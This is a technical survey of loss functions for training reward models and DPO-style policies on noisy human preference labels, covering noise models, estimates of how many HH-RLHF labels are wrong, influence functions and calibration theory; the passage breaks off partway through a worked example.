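# Robust loss functions for training reward models on noisy human preference labels

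## How a reward model is fitted to human preference labels

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then train it further to give replies that people want. The usual method for the second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model learns from many such comparisons to score any single text, and developers then train the language model (the policy) to produce text that scores highly. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) attribute the method's appeal to people being far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at specifying it.

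Many of the preference labels are wrong or disputable, and the data does not show which ones. Their effect on the reward model depends on the loss function, the measure of mismatch between model and labels that training tries to reduce. With a robust loss, a minority of bad labels changes the model's fitted scores only slightly. Most proposed robust losses modify one standard loss, which follows from a simple assumption about how people choose.

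### Preference labels and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference label records which of two texts an annotator preferred for a given prompt. It doesn't record how much better the preferred text was, or whether either text was good. The dataset that appears most often in this literature is Anthropic's HH (for "helpful and harmless", also known as HH-RLHF). For its harmlessness part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies and then picked the more harmful of two. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the replies that counted as the harmless choice and judged 43.7% of them harmful. Annotators had favoured these replies only because the alternatives were worse, so every one of those labels may be correct.

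The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small alteration. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, describe the standard construction: take a model that has already learned from good examples, and add one linear layer on top that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and text y. The model scores each text without seeing its rival. The comparison happens afterwards, by subtraction, and the result is the margin:

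z = r(x, text labelled better) − r(x, text labelled worse)

From here on, the margin z is the reward of the text labelled better minus the reward of the text labelled worse. It is positive when the model's rewards agree with the label and negative when they contradict it. Some papers put the worse text first in their formulas. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) describes a strongly contradicted label by letting the reward of the text labelled worse grow without limit, which is equivalent to z going to minus infinity.

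To learn from labels, the model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies one. The probability that an annotator prefers text a to text b is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Equal rewards give each reply a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward reply a 73% chance, and a difference of 4 gives it 98%. In the derivation that Halpern and colleagues recall, an annotator perceives each reply's reward plus a random disturbance and picks the reply with the higher total. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a roughly bell-shaped curve, the choice probability is exactly the logistic function of the reward difference. The model therefore already allows for some labels that go against the true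 order, more than a quarter of them when the difference is 1. Because the formula uses only differences, adding a constant to the reward of every reply to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### From the model to the logistic loss

Suppose there are n labelled pairs, and that the annotators' choices are independent once the rewards are fixed. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the whole set of labels the probability σ(z₁) × σ(z₂) × … × σ(zₙ). Maximum likelihood means choosing the reward model that makes this product as large as possible. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so one takes the logarithm and reverses the sign, which turns the task into minimising a sum:

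−Σ log σ(zᵢ) = Σ log(1 + exp(−zᵢ))

The logistic loss is −log σ(z), which equals log(1 + exp(−z)) because σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). It is 0.13 when the margin z is 2, 0.69 when z is 0 and 2.13 when z is −2.

This procedure is logistic regression. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, treat it as binary classification of ordered pairs of texts. A pair's class is +1 if the first text is better and −1 if the second is. The classifier's output is r(first) − r(second), and the margin is that output multiplied by the class, so a pair with a negative margin is misclassified. The logistic loss is then one choice among many functions of the margin whose behaviour under wrong labels is known from classification theory. Preference data also have a symmetry that ordinary classification lacks, because swapping the two texts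 reverses both the class and the sign of the output and so leaves the margin unchanged.

### Two routes from the labels to the text

In the older method, developers fit a separate reward model and freeze it. They then train the policy to score highly on that model, with a penalty of strength β for diverging from a reference model (normally the policy before this training).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the separate model. For any reward there is a closed formula for the policy that best balances reward against the drift penalty. Solved for the reward, the formula reads

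r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + c(x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy produces text y, π_ref is the same for the reference model, and c(x) depends on the prompt alone. In a margin c(x) cancels. What remains is a reward that the policy carries implicitly: β times the logarithm of how much more probable a text is under the policy than under the reference model. Put that reward into the logistic loss, and the preference labels train the policy directly.

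With β = 0.1, a common setting, a policy that has doubled the probability of the better text and halved that of the worse one has a margin of only 0.14. A margin of −4 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 40. Long texts can reach this difference because their probability is a product over hundreds of words and word fragments, so small shifts in each can add up.

Most experiments on robust losses use DPO, or DPO with another function of the margin in place of the logistic one. These include the main experiments in *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) and in Fujisawa and colleagues, and the language-model tests in Nishimori and colleagues. Wang and colleagues are an exception and use a separate reward model. The DPO studies therefore evaluate a policy. Some report the share of held-out pairs on which the implicit reward agrees with the label. More often they report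 a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's text to a comparison text. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to compare the policy's reply with the reply that the dataset marks as chosen. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) uses a larger reward model to compare the policy's reply with one from the same model before preference training. Win rates from the two set-ups are not comparable. Changing the loss in DPO also alters both the ranking that the policy learns and how far it moves from the reference model, and a win rate by itself cannot separate these effects.

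### How labels go wrong

Wu and colleagues distinguish poor texts, such as rambling or incoherent replies, from misranked pairs, in which the worse text is labeled as better. The robust losses in this report address misranked pairs.

Some pairs are misranked by simple mistake. Wang and colleagues print a pair from HH in which a user asks how to study for a test efficiently, and the label prefers the reply "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute other errors to tired or inattentive workers, people without the expertise to judge, and AI judges, which supply many of the labels in newer datasets and tend to favour long answers even when these contain errors. Nishimori and colleagues add annotators who prefer GPT-4's answers to GPT-3's regardless of quality.

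A bias toward longer responses is harder to deal with than carelessness. Random mistakes partly cancel over many pairs, but this bias favors the longer response every time. A reward model can easily detect length, so it can learn to agree with the biased labels.

### How many labels are inconsistent

Agreement between people gives a first indication of how noisy preference labels are. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. If every pair had a clear answer and two equally reliable annotators made mistakes independently, 63% agreement would imply that each mislabels about 24% of pairs, and 72.6% that each mislabels about 16%. Real pairs often have no clear answer, so the true error rate is probably lower.

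The literature on HH often repeats a single figure. Fujisawa and colleagues write that the dataset reportedly contains over 25% inconsistent feedback and cite three papers, none of which is an obvious source. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, propose a change to the later, policy-training stage and give no such figure. Wu and colleagues infer "inherent label noise" because their robust method beats DPO on the unaltered data, which supports the presence of some noise but doesn't measure how much. Chehbouni and colleagues audited the dataset's content, with the results described above.

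The figure most likely comes from a January 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues. They trained ten reward models on HH, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the ten margins for every training pair. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, so the figure is the share of labels that the models, taken together, contradict even after training on them. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 relabel the validation set and compared its choices with the original labels. GPT-4 agreed with the label on only 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest average margins, and on 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. For pairs with margins near zero, agreement was 54.4%, close to chance. The most negative margins therefore do mostly indicate bad labels, but the 25% also includes pairs just below zero, which are close calls.

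Fujisawa and colleagues also arrive at about 25%, using a different method, an estimator derived from their own robust loss. This agreement offers only limited support for the figure, because the same estimator at its default setting returned 24% in a test on film reviews after they had deliberately flipped 40% of the labels. It did much better on a cleaned version of HH, so the estimate has some value, but the true figure may be higher.

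Other estimates for HH vary. The cleaned training set in *Elephant in the Room* (2024) has 51,714 pairs listed as "Same" and 20,938 as "Opposite". "Opposite" appears to mean that the second judgement reversed the original label, which would make the rate 29%. In the test data, the rate is 38% for harmlessness and 24% for helpfulness. At the low end, Wu and colleagues note that a method that needs an assumed error rate did well on HH when that rate was set to 10%.

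Pan and colleagues compare several datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a model's predictions conflict with it:

| Dataset | Labelled by | Entries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Humans | 355,456 | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |

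The high figures probably overstate the noise. Pan and colleagues score texts one at a time. Their 321,600 entries for HH are twice its roughly 161,000 pairs, which suggests that each text in a pair counts separately as good or bad. If so, a decent reply that lost to a better one would look mislabelled. The low figures may understate the noise, since an AI judge with a steady bias produces consistent labels, which are rarely flagged.

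There is some evidence that HH is noisier than comparable datasets. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped growing shares of labels in four datasets and measured the confidence of the resulting reward models. Confidence fell towards 50% faster on HH and LMSYS than on the other two, as expected if their labels were already noisy. But HH also contains more pairs of near-identical replies, which would have the same effect. A fitted model contradicts about a quarter of HH labels, but nobody in this literature has established how many of those labels the annotators would withdraw on a second look.

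### Three models of label noise

Theory about robust losses needs a precise statement of how errors arise. The simplest is a single flip rate ε: each recorded label is the reverse of the true preference with the same probability, below one half, whatever the pair. Chowdhury and colleagues use this model and lay the flips on top of the Bradley–Terry randomness, which gives

P(label favours a over b) = (1 − ε) σ(r(a) − r(b)) + ε σ(r(b) − r(a))

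With a flip rate of ε = 0.1 and a reward difference of 4, the better text gets 88.6% of the labels instead of 98.2%. Its share never passes 90%, however large the difference. If the two texts are equally good, each still gets 50%. Their theory assumes ε is known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that does best on data held back from training.

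In a second model, the error rate depends on which text is truly better. Nishimori and colleagues write ε_p for the probability of a wrong label when the first text is better, and ε_n when the second is. They then show that the distinction largely disappears for reward models. Because the order of the texts is arbitrary, each pair can be swapped at random, which replaces both rates with their average, weighted by how often each text is better. If the first text is better in 80% of pairs, with ε_p = 0 and ε_n = 0.5, the average is 10%.

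The average error rate measures how many labels are wrong, but it also matters which ones are wrong. Suppose that the GPT-4 text always stands first and is truly better in 70% of pairs, and that the annotator always picks it. The average error rate is 30%, yet a reward model can fit every label perfectly just by detecting GPT-4's style. It could not do this if 30% of the labels were flipped at random. Nishimori and colleagues require both error rates to stay below one half, which excludes this annotator, who is always wrong when the second text is better. However, they use much the same annotator to motivate their model.

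In the most general model, the error probability varies from pair to pair. Pan and colleagues, who work with single texts, write it as ρ(x) and argue that annotators make more errors on ambiguous items. Where ρ(x) exceeds one half, most labels on that item are wrong, and training on them teaches the model the wrong answer. Gao and colleagues simulated two versions for pairs. In one, the chance of an error shrinks as the reward gap widens; in the other, the annotator compares rewards with Gaussian noise added. At equal overall error rates, both harmed a DPO-trained policy about as much as uniform flips did. None of their simulations included a systematic bias towards length or source, so the result does not cover the GPT-4 enthusiast.

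The two groups also count noise differently. Gao and colleagues count every label that contradicts the order of the true rewards, including the contradictions that the Bradley–Terry model itself predicts. Chowdhury and colleagues count only the flips added on top of those. The same 20% noise rate can therefore describe cleaner data in the first group's paper than in the second's.

All three models assume that there is a true preference, which the label can get wrong. Often there is one. Nobody, on reflection, prefers "That's a tough one" to useful advice, for example. But competent annotators can also disagree because they value different things, such as candour over tact, and Halpern and colleagues object that standard reward modelling treats such conflict as noisy observation of a shared truth. In practice, labelling errors and differences in values are hard to tell apart, and people are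 not always consistent even with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) documents annotators in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, whose own scores on closely similar prompts differ by 15 points or more, which differences in values between people cannot explain. A loss function of the kind derived above cannot separate a careless label from a considered minority view when both produce the same margin, because it depends only on the margin.

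## How the slope of the loss decides what a wrong label does

Training changes a reward model's parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the loss ℓ depends only on the margin z, the chain rule splits the step that one labelled pair contributes into two factors:

step from one pair ∝ −ℓ′(z) × ∇z

The factor ∇z is the gradient of the margin, the direction in which the parameters must move to raise the score of the text labelled better relative to the other text. It depends on the model and the two texts, and it is the same for every loss. The loss supplies only −ℓ′(z), the steepness of its descent at the current margin, which is the label's weight in the update. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) writes the update in this form for DPO and related methods. A wrong label pushes the two scores in the wrong direction,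 and the slope determines how strongly.

### Six losses at the same margin

The table compares six losses, using formulas equivalent to those in Nishimori et al. A "steep" tail means that the loss grows faster than linearly as the margin becomes very negative, and a "bounded" tail means that it levels off.

| Loss | Formula | Pull, −ℓ′(z) | Tail | Pull at z = 0 | Pull at z = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
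| Exponential | exp(−z) | exp(−z) | Steep | 1 | 148 |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | 2(1 − z) | Steep | 2 | 12 |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−z)) | σ(−z) | Linear | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 below z = 1, then 0 | Linear | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + exp(z)) | σ(z) σ(−z) | Bounded | 0.25 | 0.0066 |
| Ramp | 1/2 − z/2, cut off at 0 and 1 | 1/2 between z = −1 and z = 1, otherwise 0 | Bounded | 0.5 | 0 |

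At z = −5, the model scores the recorded choice far below the alternative, giving it a probability of 0.7% under the Bradley–Terry model. Across the six losses, the magnitude of the slope at this point ranges from 0 to 148.

Multiplying a loss by a constant scales every label's pull equally, and changing the learning rate could cancel the effect, so the useful comparison is between labels under the same loss. Under the exponential loss, the contradicted label counts 148 times as much as a label on two texts with equal scores. It counts six times as much under the squared loss, twice as much under the logistic loss, and the same under the hinge loss. It counts about a fortieth as much under the sigmoid loss and not at all under the ramp loss.

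The labels that the model already fits also matter, because they hold the scores in place. Under the logistic loss, a correct label at a margin of 2 has a pull of 0.12, so one wrong label at −5 pulls as hard as about eight of them. Tang and colleagues point out that losses also differ at large positive margins. Under the exponential and logistic losses, the pull weakens but never stops, so the model keeps widening the gaps between pairs it already ranks correctly. The hinge loss stops pulling at z = 1, while the squared loss pulls larger margins back towards 1.

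At the start of DPO training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is 0 and every label has the same weight. Tang and colleagues show with a Taylor expansion that smooth losses all behave much like the squared loss while margins stay small. The tail of the loss begins to matter only once training has separated some of the pairs.

### Three grades of robustness

Robust statistics has a tool for measuring how far bad data can move an estimate, the influence function. Suppose a small share ε of the labels is wrong. The fitted parameters then move away from their clean-data values by roughly ε times the influence. Fujisawa and colleagues derive it for DPO, and the same steps work for any smooth loss of the margin:

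influence = −H⁻¹ × average of ℓ′(z) ∇z over the flipped pairs

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss on the clean data, and it measures how strongly the correct labels constrain the parameters. The margins z are the margins that a model trained on clean labels would give to the flipped labels. If ∇z is bounded, as Fujisawa and colleagues assume, the slope of the loss alone determines how the influence behaves as z goes to minus infinity.

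Different kinds of average show the three possible outcomes. Suppose five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand a year, and a sixth with an enormous income joins them. The mean rises without limit as the sixth income grows, so that income's influence is unbounded. The median moves from 40 to 45 thousand whether the sixth person earns a hundred thousand or a billion, so the influence is bounded but not zero. Some estimators, such as one that uses Tukey's biweight function, give the sixth income no weight once it is far enough from the rest. Statisticians call these estimators redescending, because the influence rises at first and then returns to zero.

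The losses in the table fall into the same three grades. The exponential and squared losses have unbounded influence. The logistic and hinge losses have bounded influence, because the magnitude of their slope never exceeds 1. The sigmoid and ramp losses are redescending. Standard DPO uses the logistic loss, so it falls in the same grade, and Fujisawa and colleagues prove that its common variants are not redescending either.

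The influence function is exact only as the share of wrong labels approaches zero, and the estimated shares for HH are far from zero. The grades also cover only extreme margins, whereas many errors fall on close pairs. A wrong label at z = −0.5 has a pull of 0.235 under the sigmoid loss, just below that loss's maximum of 0.25. A redescending loss gives such an error almost the same pull as a correct label on an equally close pair.

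### How flips shrink a fitted margin

Suppose annotators prefer text a to text b 90% of the time, and 20% of labels are then flipped at random. Text a receives 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 74% of the recorded labels. The flips reduce the margin that the logistic loss fits from log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05.

The margin settles at 1.05 because the upward and downward pulls on it balance there. At a margin of 2.20, each label that favours response a pulls it up with a weight of 0.10, and each label that favours response b pulls it down with a weight of 0.90. Since 74% of the labels favour a and 26% favour b, the total pull is 0.074 upwards and 0.234 downwards, so the margin falls.

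The margin is less than half its former size, but it keeps its sign. The sign stays the same at any flip rate ε below one half, because flips multiply the distance between the preference and 50% by 1 − 2ε, which stays positive. Flips shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones. At a flip rate of 0.2, a true margin of 0.41 shrinks by about 40% to 0.24, while a true margin of 3.89 shrinks by two-thirds to 1.31. No fitted margin can exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 at this flip rate, however clear the preference. These compressed rewards matter when developers later optimise a policy against them.

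Flipped labels are hard to tell from honest ones. In the same example, 26% of labels favour b, of which 18 percentage points are flips and 8 are honest choices by annotators who preferred b. If the true margin were 1 instead of 2.20, only about 40% of the labels against the better text would be flips. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a general limit. Even if somebody knows the true margin d exactly, and considers a flip as likely as not before seeing the label, their best guess about whether it was flipped is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + exp(|d|)). That is 27% for a margin of 1 and 0.7% for a margin of 5. Finding every flip among n comparisons requires margins of the order of log n, or about 10 for 20,000 comparisons. Any loss that discounts labels that contradict the reward model will therefore discount some honest ones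 too.

### What classification calibration promises

Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe worked out in 2006 which losses lead a classifier to the right side of 50%. In terms of preferences, let η be the share of labels that favour text a over text b, and let t be the difference r(a) − r(b). The average loss on this pair is

η ℓ(t) + (1 − η) ℓ(−t)

A loss is classification-calibrated if, whenever η differs from one half, no t that is zero or has the wrong sign can bring this average to its lowest possible value or arbitrarily close to it. A convex loss is calibrated if and only if it has a well-defined, negative slope at zero, a condition restated in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022). The exponential, squared, logistic and hinge losses all meet this condition. Non-convex losses can also be calibrated, and *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*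 (2022) lists the ramp and sigmoid losses as examples.

*Unified Binary and Multiclass Margin-Based Classification* (2023) states the guarantee as a limit. If a sequence of models brings the average loss ever closer to the lowest value any function could reach, its rate of wrong classifications also approaches the lowest possible rate. For preference data, this means the model ends up ordering each pair the way most of its recorded labels do, so the learned order is correct only where most of those labels are right.

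Calibration also does not determine the size of a margin. As Nishimori and colleagues explain, the minimiser of the logistic or squared loss reveals the proportion η, whereas the minimiser of a sigmoid or ramp loss shows only whether η is above or below one half. All six losses in the table are calibrated, so calibration gives no reason to prefer one of them. Even minimising the exponential loss, for which a single label can have unlimited influence, would order every pair correctly under random flips if the assumptions held.

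Those assumptions are demanding. They require unlimited data and training that finds the lowest loss, which is harder to ensure for the non-convex sigmoid and ramp losses. The model must also be able to represent any function, so that it can minimise the loss on each pair independently. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) notes that such results need either a very rich class of models or one that happens to contain the best possible predictor.

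### Why noise still does harm

A reward model gives each text a single score and uses it in every comparison, so even with unlimited capacity it can't fit each gap separately. Suppose four texts A, B, C and D have true rewards 5, 4, 2 and 0, the flip rate is 0.2, and almost all comparisons are between A and D, B and C, or C and D. The logistic loss shrinks the gap of 5 between A and D to 1.36 and each of the two gaps of 2 to 0.99. With D at zero, A scores 1.36 and B scores 1.97, so the model ranks B above A, and more labels of the same kind won't help. If annotators compare A and B directly, 64% of their labels will favour A, but a few such comparisons can't outweigh the rest. Without flips, the logistic loss would recover all four rewards.

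This example shows a gap in one argument for calibrated losses. Nishimori and colleagues use calibration to prove that the best-fitting reward ranks all texts correctly if every pair has some chance of appearing and most of its labels follow the true order. The example can meet both conditions and still have a best-fitting reward that ranks texts wrongly. The proof requires that a difference of two scores can reach the lowest loss available to any function of the pair, which is generally false for the logistic and hinge losses when labels are noisy. The proof does work for the sigmoid and ramp losses, because scaling up correctly ranked scores until every margin is large brings the loss as low as it can go.

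A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every text, so a wrong label on one pair also changes the scores of similar texts.

Wrong labels also increase the amount of data needed. A flipped label cancels a correct one, so n labels with flip rate ε contain a net signal of n(1 − 2ε), while the random variation around it hardly shrinks. Reaching the same certainty therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derive this factor for DPO and for its squared and hinge counterparts. In their analysis, the number of labels needed also grows when the model's internal representations of each class of example are loosely clustered or those of the two classes are close together.

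They tested the prediction on Anthropic's persona datasets, collections of short statements that each probe for a particular behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B represents the two classes far apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" and closer together for "desire to remove safety precautions". Under all three losses, accuracy on the first behaviour stayed high up to higher flip rates than accuracy on the second. Classifying these statements is much simpler than choosing between two long replies. The theory also covers only a limited number of training steps, before a model can memorise individual labels.

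More data can compensate for random noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 labels, a third of which differed from their noiseless versions purely because of Bradley–Terry randomness. The scaling trend found with noiseless labels persisted, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper's theory predicts this trend only for larger numbers of comparisons.

Wrong labels do clear damage when the dataset is smaller. Nishimori and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, in which the larger digit had the higher reward. With the logistic loss, its accuracy on new pairs fell from 89.8% without flips to 73.9% at a flip rate of 0.2 and 58.3% at 0.4. If only calibration mattered, accuracy would not have fallen. The pattern is the same in language models. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B scored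 0.843 on a standard benchmark after training on the original labels, and 0.757 when half of them were arbitrary. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with DPO on about 20,000 comparisons. Its win rate against a policy trained the same way on clean labels fell from 50% to 45.9% at a flip rate of 0.1, and to 34.5% at 0.3.

Some of this harm probably comes from memorisation. The fitted margin of 1.05 in the earlier example is a compromise between many labels on one pair, but preference datasets usually have only one label per pair. A model with enough parameters can lower its training loss further by learning each label individually, right or wrong. Standard training does not inevitably lead to this, since a model may still minimise the average loss by compromising, and the HH reward models of Wang and colleagues left many of their own training labels unfitted. Pan and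 colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that memorisation is inevitable because the average loss on noisy data includes the loss on the wrong labels. Memorisation is still a danger when training goes on for long. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a standard Bradley–Terry reward model fitted the noisy labels while its peak performance declined steadily as flips increased.

The slope of the loss affects how strongly training pushes the model to memorise wrong labels. If 10% of labels are wrong and all margins start at zero, the wrong labels initially supply 10% of the summed slope magnitudes. Once the model has learned the true order well enough to put correct labels at a margin of 4 and wrong ones at −4, that share rises to 86% under the logistic loss and 99.7% under the exponential loss, because both losses are much flatter at 4 than at −4. Under the sigmoid loss, whose slope is the same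 at both margins, the share is still 10%.

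## Convex losses with steep and with linear tails

A loss is convex if its slope never decreases as the margin grows. A label's influence on training therefore never weakens as its margin becomes more negative, so a convex loss cannot be redescending. The exponential, squared, logistic and hinge losses are all convex. If the reward is a linear function of the parameters, a convex loss also ensures that every local minimum of the average loss is a global minimum, so training cannot get stuck at a worse one.

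### One family of losses

Three common methods for training a policy directly on preference labels minimise different convex functions of the same margin. DPO uses the logistic loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the squared loss, and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss, to which its original version adds a supervised learning term. Tang and colleagues treat all three as cases of generalised preference optimisation, which applies any convex function f with a negative slope at zero to βρ, the margin z of the implicit reward. Here ρ is the log-ratio of policy to reference model for the text labelled better, minus the same log-ratio for the other text. They prove that the policy that minimises this loss is the one a developer would get by fitting a separate reward model with f and then optimising it perfectly under the KL penalty. The effect of a loss on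 a reward model therefore carries over to the policy, at least when training reaches the minimum.

The table shows the reward gap that each loss gives when fitted to one pair alone. The pair is from the earlier example, in which label flips at a rate of 0.2 cut the preferred text's share of the labels from 90% to 74%.

| Loss | Formula | Method | Fitted gap, 90% | Fitted gap, 74% | Pull beyond z = 1 |
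|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(−z) | – | 1.10 | 0.52 | Weakens, never stops |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | IPO | 0.80 | 0.48 | Reverses |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − z)² | – | 0.80 | 0.48 | Stops |
| Cubic hinge | max(0, 1 − z)³ | – | 0.50 | 0.26 | Stops |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−z)) | DPO | 2.20 | 1.05 | Weakens, never stops |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | SLiC | 1.00 | 1.00 | Stops |

No loss does anything alarming to an isolated pair. The differences appear when the same parameters have to serve many pairs at once.

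### Steep tails

Under the exponential loss, a single wrong label can do great damage because its gradient can be far larger than a correct label's. If correct labels have a margin of 4 and a wrong one has a margin of −4, the gradient with respect to the margin is e⁸, or about 3,000, times as large for the wrong label as for each correct one. A small parameter change that raises the wrong label's margin and lowers the margin of each of 2,000 correct labels by the same amount would still reduce the loss.

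Under the squared loss, when a correct label has a margin of 4, a gradient of magnitude 6 pushes the margin back towards 1. If a share η of the labels on a pair favour one text, the fitted gap is 2η − 1, which cannot exceed 1, so wrong labels have large negative margins less often than under the exponential loss. Large gaps can still arise, for example when gaps add up along a chain of comparisons, and the gradient on a wrong label then grows without limit as the gap widens.

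Uniform random flips, however, do little harm under the squared loss. They multiply every 2η − 1 by 1 − 2ε, so with enough data all fitted scores shrink by the same factor and keep their order. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, give this argument for linear classifiers and credit the result to Manwani and Sastry.

However, the order is only as good as the one the loss would have found without flips. In the earlier example, texts A, B, C and D have true rewards of 5, 4, 2 and 0, and almost all comparisons are between A and D, B and C, or C and D. With D's score set to zero and no flips, the squared loss gives A a score of 0.99 and B a score of 1.52, which is the wrong order. Flips at a rate of 0.2 reduce the scores to 0.59 and 0.91, so the order stays wrong. The logistic loss orders A and B correctly without flips but wrongly with them. Tang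 and colleagues explain that if both texts in every pair are drawn at random from one pool, the squared loss scores each text by its probability of beating a random member of that pool, up to scale and a constant. A text's score therefore also depends on which texts it is compared with.

The polynomial hinge losses, max(0, 1 − z)ᵏ, have a steep tail and are zero at margins of 1 or more. For k = 2, the loss equals the squared loss at margins below 1. Higher powers make the tail steeper. The gradient for a label at a margin of −5 is 6 times as large as for a label at 0 when k = 2, and 36 times as large when k = 3.

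### Linear tails

Under the logistic loss, one wrong label at a margin of −4 contributes about as much gradient as 55 correct labels at a margin of 4, compared with about 3,000 under the exponential loss.

Like the exponential loss, the logistic loss on a label keeps falling as the gap in favour of the preferred text grows. If 99 labels favour one text and one favours the other, the fitted gap is log 99, or about 4.6. If all the labels agree, there is no finite optimum. Since most preference datasets have one label per pair, a model flexible enough to fit each pair separately can keep widening every gap in the labelled direction, even for mislabelled pairs. The paper that introduced IPO presented this as a failure of DPO. Tang and colleagues are less worried, because real preferences are almost never unanimous.

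The hinge loss fits a gap of 1 to any majority, so flips do not change the gap of an isolated pair, but the fitted gap is also the same for a 55% preference as for a 95% one. Labels with a margin above 1 contribute no gradient. If the correct labels have a margin of 2, a wrong label on another pair can shift the shared parameters without any opposing gradient from them until their margins fall to 1. Below 1, each correct label contributes its full gradient against the shift.

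### The shape of the loss as a regulariser

DPO and its relatives have no separate term that keeps the policy near the reference model, so the loss itself has to do this. The Taylor expansion of Tang and colleagues, written out around ρ = 0, shows how:

f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) βρ + ½ f″(0) β²ρ²

The linear term lowers the loss as the policy shifts probability towards the text labelled better. The quadratic term penalises any departure from the reference model. The ratio |f″(0) / f′(0)| sets the balance between them. It is 1 for the squared and exponential losses and ½ for the logistic loss. The logistic loss therefore needs a β twice as large to restrain the policy equally at the start of training.

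Further from the reference model, the outcome depends on the shape of the loss at large positive margins. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with three possible replies, a reference model that gives each the same probability, and labels that always rank them in the same order. Under the logistic and exponential losses, the probability of the best reply climbs towards 100% whatever the value of β. Under the squared loss, the result depends on β. With β = 1, the three probabilities settle at 56%, 29% and 15%, but with β = 0.1 the best reply gets 99.9%.

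The same mechanism limits the effect of a memorised wrong label. Under the hinge loss, a mislabelled pair stops changing the policy once βρ = 1, whereas the logistic loss has no such stopping point. When βρ reaches 1, the odds of the worse text against the better one have risen by a factor of 2.7 if β = 1, and by a factor of about 22,000 if β = 0.1.

These losses restrain the policy on the texts in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF is an average over texts that the policy itself produces. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the quadratic term matches that of the KL penalty only if the term is computed on the policy's own samples instead of the dataset. A policy can therefore stay close to the reference model on the labelled texts but drift away from it elsewhere. When Tang and colleagues tuned β for each loss, the policies performed about equally well, so the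 choice among these losses may matter less than the choice of β.

### A linear problem that defeats convex losses

Boosting algorithms build a classifier as a weighted vote of many simple rules. AdaBoost, the best known, minimises the exponential loss and often does badly on noisy data. The usual explanation is that it puts very large weights on mislabelled examples. Partly for this reason, later variants replaced the exponential tail with a linear one. LogitBoost uses the logistic loss, and MadaBoost uses a loss that is linear for negative margins and exponential for positive ones.

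*Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2010) proved that a linear tail is not enough to make a convex loss robust to randomly flipped labels. The theorem covers every convex loss that has a continuous slope, never rises, slopes downwards at zero and approaches zero for large margins. For any such loss and any flip rate between 0 and ½, there is a small dataset that a linear rule can classify perfectly, but the linear rule that minimises the loss on the flipped labels gets half of the examples wrong.

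The construction needs only four examples and two features, and it translates directly into preferences. Suppose that a text's reward is a weighted sum of its accuracy and its length, and that the more accurate text is always the better one. The dataset has four pairs:

- In one pair, the better text is far more accurate (by 1) and equally long.
- In one pair, it is slightly more accurate (by 0.05) and much longer (by 0.25).
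- In two pairs, it is slightly more accurate (by 0.05) and slightly shorter (by 0.05).

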